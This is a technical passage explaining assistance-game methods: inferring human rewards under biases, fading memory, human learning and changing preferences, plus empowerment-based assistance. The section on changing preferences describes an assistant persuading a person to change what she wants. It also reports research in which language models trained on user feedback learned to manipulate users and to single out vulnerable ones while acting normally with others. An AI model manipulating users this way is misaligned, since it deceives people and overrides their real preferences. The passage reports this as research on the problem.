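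A designer should therefore not choose a human model by prediction error alone. In the Minecraft experiments, too, the human model that predicted people best did not produce the best assistant.

### Reward or bias?

An assistant could instead try to learn the person's biases along with her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Suppose someone always does whatever is best for making soup. At least three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

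- She wants soup and chooses her best action.
- She wants to avoid soup and always chooses her worst action.
- She has no preference and acts out of habit.

All three explanations give every action the same probability in every state, so under Bayes' rule, watching her never changes their relative odds, even though they require very different help. Asking her doesn't remove the problem either, because the assistant has to assume something about how her answers relate to what she wants.

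Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity isn't enough, in general, to favour the first explanation, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The assistant needs assumptions that don't come from observing her, such as that people usually choose what they like over what they dislike.

In practice, designers make such assumptions by allowing only a few kinds of bias. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that suggests actions to a person who stays in control. The assistant keeps a probability distribution over the person's reward and biases. In one test, simulated people plan a day trip by choosing from 100 places. About half of them have an anchoring bias, meaning they refuse to consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route.

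An assistant that models the bias infers less about a person's tastes from a rejection. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the assistant suggests a distant museum and the person declines. Without the bias, someone who dislikes museums declines with probability 0.9, and someone who likes them declines with probability 0.1. Someone with the bias always declines. Starting from even odds that the person dislikes museums, an assistant that ignores the bias becomes 90% sure that they do. An assistant that gives the bias a prior probability of one half becomes only 63% sure, and it can then learn more by suggesting a museum close to the person's route.

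De Peuter and Kaski compared their assistant, which inferred whether a person had the bias, with one that assumed nobody had it and one that assumed everybody did. Their assistant led to significantly better trips after 11 interactions. In a second test, the simulated person managed stock but was too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. She earned 124 alone, 186 with advice, and 188 when a program given her true reward made all the decisions.

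Planning with this approach requires more computation because the hidden state now includes both a reward and a bias. Six recipes and five possible biases give 30 combinations, and the number of beliefs on a grid with steps of 0.1 grows from 3,003 to more than 635 million. De Peuter and Kaski used tree search, drawing a reward and a bias at the start of each simulation. In the day-trip test, the assistant ran 750,000 simulations per decision and looked only two suggestions ahead. The tests used only simulated people and did not cover biases outside the assistant's model.

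Some biases also change over time. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on what she remembers but whose memories fade or become corrupted. In the test task, she has to see an object, remember it, and walk to the matching arm of a maze. An assistant that understands why she takes a wrong turn can give her a hint about the object, or tell her where to go if her memory is very poor.

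To interpret her actions, the assistant has to consider every history she might now remember. The belief update took little computation in a CIRL game because θ never changes, whereas her memories change. With |S| world states, exact inference after t steps takes time proportional to |S|ᵗ · t!, which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten states and ten steps.

Zhu and colleagues sample possible memory capacities and, for each one, possible memories. The time is then proportional to the product of the two sample sizes and t · |S|. With samples of 20 and 100, that product is 200,000 for the same example. In simulation, the method recovered the person's memory capacity from fewer than 100 observed steps. But it assumes that her reward is known, and it uses a policy computed in advance for each capacity. If her reward were hidden too, the assistant would need a policy for every combination of capacity and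 reward.

### When the human is still learning

People often don't know what they want until they have tried it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study an assistant for such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

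1. The human asks for an arm, based on the rewards she has seen so far.
2. The assistant sees her request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. She sees the reward. The assistant sees only which arm it pulled.

If she already knew the rewards and only made occasional mistakes, the assistant could easily help her by pulling whichever arm she had asked for most often. Suppose there are two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.5, and she asks for the better one 70% of the time. Chan and colleagues' bound then limits the total expected loss to about 6, however long the game lasts. Someone who has to learn the rewards alone can't achieve this, because in a standard bandit the expected loss must keep growing at least logarithmically.

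The same assistant can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose each visit to a familiar café is worth 0.5, while each visit to a new one is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. She always asks for the café with the better average so far. If her first visit to the new one is bad, which happens 20% of the time, she never asks for it again. An assistant that follows her most frequent request won't take her there either, so she loses an average of 0.3 per visit from then on.

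The likelihood is wrong here because it treats each request as new evidence of what she likes, when all her requests may depend on the same bad visit. The assistant can solve this by occasionally trying each arm, less and less often, and otherwise pulling the arm she requests most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then goes to zero if she requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other.

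The experiments used a game with four arms and 50 rounds, in which each arm gave a reward of 0 or 1. The assistant was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows how much the assistant changed the human's total reward.

| How the human learns | Assistant has the correct model | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best arm so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
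| Stays after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that could still turn out well, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring her learning was worse than not helping in every case but one. Even with the correct model, the assistant slightly hurt the near-optimal learner. It could have avoided any loss by following her requests, so its training was imperfect.

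Modelling how the human learns also helps only if the model is roughly right. The assistant trained for the first kind of human in the table also helped the next three kinds, but no other assistant helped the first kind. The assistant trained for the near-optimal learner made almost everyone worse off.

A human who stays with an arm after a reward and switches when there is none learns poorly on her own, because she leaves good arms after a single failure. But the assistant can infer from each of her requests whether the last pull gave a reward. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can therefore do as well with her as an optimal player who sees the rewards directly. More generally, the assistant can't reliably find the best arm unless the human's requests carry enough information about it.

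Planning for a learner is harder because the hidden state includes what she has seen. The assistant knows how often it pulled each arm but not how often each one succeeded. After 50 pulls spread as evenly as possible over four arms, there are 13 × 13 × 14 × 14 = 33,124 possible combinations of success counts. The assistant can also influence what she learns. In a version where it could either pull an arm itself or let her choose, it learned to try the arms for her, then watch what she chose, and finally pull her favourite.

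Chan and colleagues tested only simple simulated learners in an environment whose state never changes. A household assistant would work with people who learn in more complicated ways, and its actions can affect what happens later, as when serving an unfamiliar dish spoils the rest of the evening.

### When the reward changes

The belief update in a CIRL game never discounts old evidence. If someone's behavior doubles the odds on soup each day for ten days, and they then start to prefer sandwiches, the assistant needs another ten days of opposite evidence just to return to even odds.

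An assistant that allows for changing preferences adapts faster. Suppose it assumes a 5% chance each day that she has switched to the other meal. The probability it assigns to her wanting soup then never rises much above 0.95, and three days of opposite evidence are enough for it to consider a sandwich more likely. The drawback is that it never becomes very sure what someone with stable tastes wants.

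Planning is much harder when the assistant can change what people want. Suppose a person wants soup, which the assistant makes successfully 60% of the time. It could instead spend one day persuading her to prefer sandwiches, which it never gets wrong. Over n days, making soup earns 0.6n on average. Persuasion earns n − 1 if the planner judges each meal by what she wants that day, which is more than soup earns whenever n is at least 3. But those sandwiches are worth nothing if the planner judges them by her original preference.

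A planner that assumes a fixed θ would not deliberately look for this plan, but training on people's reactions can still produce it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that existing methods built on fixed preferences may implicitly reward systems for influencing users in ways the users don't want. The paper defines a dynamic-reward MDP, in which the reward function is part of the state and the assistant's actions can change it.

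Judging everything by the person's original preferences solves only part of the problem. If she becomes a vegetarian for her own reasons, the assistant would keep making her meat soup. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what an assistant should aim for when preferences change, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the assistant too cautious.

They also find that a shorter planning horizon can help somewhat. In the sandwich example, an assistant that plans only one or two days ahead has no reason to persuade her. The methods in the earlier sections aim to make longer plans tractable, so they could also increase the incentive for this kind of influence. However, a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that brings immediate reward, and it rules out useful long-term help.

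Williams, Carroll and colleagues later found a related problem in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), they trained models on positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving it. When only a small fraction of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest.

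### How approximations make these errors worse

An exact planner with a false assumption at least uses all the evidence it gets. Approximate planners discard some of it, and they usually use the same false assumption to decide what to discard.

Belief compression uses the model of the human to decide which candidates to merge, such as mild and hot soup in the kitchen without chilli. If the real person keeps reaching for the pepper, the compressed belief can't record that evidence. Dropping rare candidates is even riskier. If the planner had dropped the unlikely salad candidate to save time, ten actions could not have restored it.

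Point-based methods prepare the assistant only for beliefs that the assumed human's actions would produce. When Malik and colleagues' version of PBVI adds a belief, it simulates the human's next action from the same model it uses for planning. A real person may lead the assistant to very different beliefs, for which its stored plans may be poor. If the model of the human is deterministic, a single unexpected action can have probability zero under every candidate reward, and then Bayes' rule cannot update the belief.

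In tree search, an action with low probability under the model may not appear in any simulation. If its probability is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 simulations contains it. A person who often takes such actions would leave the planner with no particles when the person's actions are most informative.

De Peuter and Kaski saw a different failure of particle beliefs in their day-trip test. A person could be interested in any of more than a million combinations of 20 topics, but the assistant had only 1,024 particles and never replaced them. Late in the task, its estimate of the person's reward had low uncertainty but a large error. The same happened to the methods they compared it with. Their assistant still did well, which they attribute partly to people being able to reject its bad suggestions, a safeguard that is missing when an assistant acts on its own.

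Macro-actions delay the assistant's response to a correction, and a false assumption can prevent the response altogether. The soup routine in the earlier section stopped when the odds of soup against a sandwich had fallen by a factor of nine. If the person wants a tomato salad and keeps adding tomatoes, each one multiplies the odds of soup by seven, so the routine never stops. Adding a rule that stops the routine when her actions are improbable under every candidate would not help here, because adding tomatoes is probable if she wants soup. The assistant also needs a stop command that works regardless of what the assistant believes.

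### Assistance without a belief over rewards

Empowerment methods avoid many of these problems by not estimating the reward at all. They aim to give the person more control over what happens next. Her empowerment in state s over k steps is

E(s) = max I(aᴴ₁, …, aᴴ_k ; s_k)

where s_k is the state k steps later and the maximum is over the ways she could choose her actions. I is mutual information, which measures how many bits her actions determine about that state. If the world has no chance events, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Someone who can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. If the assistant unlocks a door and doubles that number, she has 4.

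Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed this approach in *AvE* for cases with many possible goals or goals the designer can't list. Empowerment is hard to calculate when states are continuous, so they used a substitute that takes less computation and could run in real time, and tested it with people steering a simulated vehicle. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate the person's influence from learned representations of states and actions, which lets the approach handle larger problems. The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* is a more recent example.

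An assistant of this kind can't be wrong about θ, since it has no Θ. It also has no direct reason to persuade her to want sandwiches, because the number of states she can reach doesn't depend on which she prefers. But the designer must still decide which differences between states count and how far ahead to look, and can get either wrong. If the state description records the position of every chair, the assistant may clear the floor so that she can move the chairs around, even if she only wants to eat.

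The assistant also has to assume that the person it is helping can use the options it gives her. Unlocking a door doesn't help her if she doesn't know it is unlocked. Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. If two people share a kitchen with one stove, keeping the stove free for one of them may mean stopping the other from cooking.

The largest assumption is that the person needs more options. If four meals are still possible, she has 2 bits of control over dinner. Adding an ingredient that only soup uses would leave one meal and 0 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore avoid adding it even if her behaviour made it almost certain that she wanted soup, whereas a planner with a good belief over rewards would help her cook the soup.
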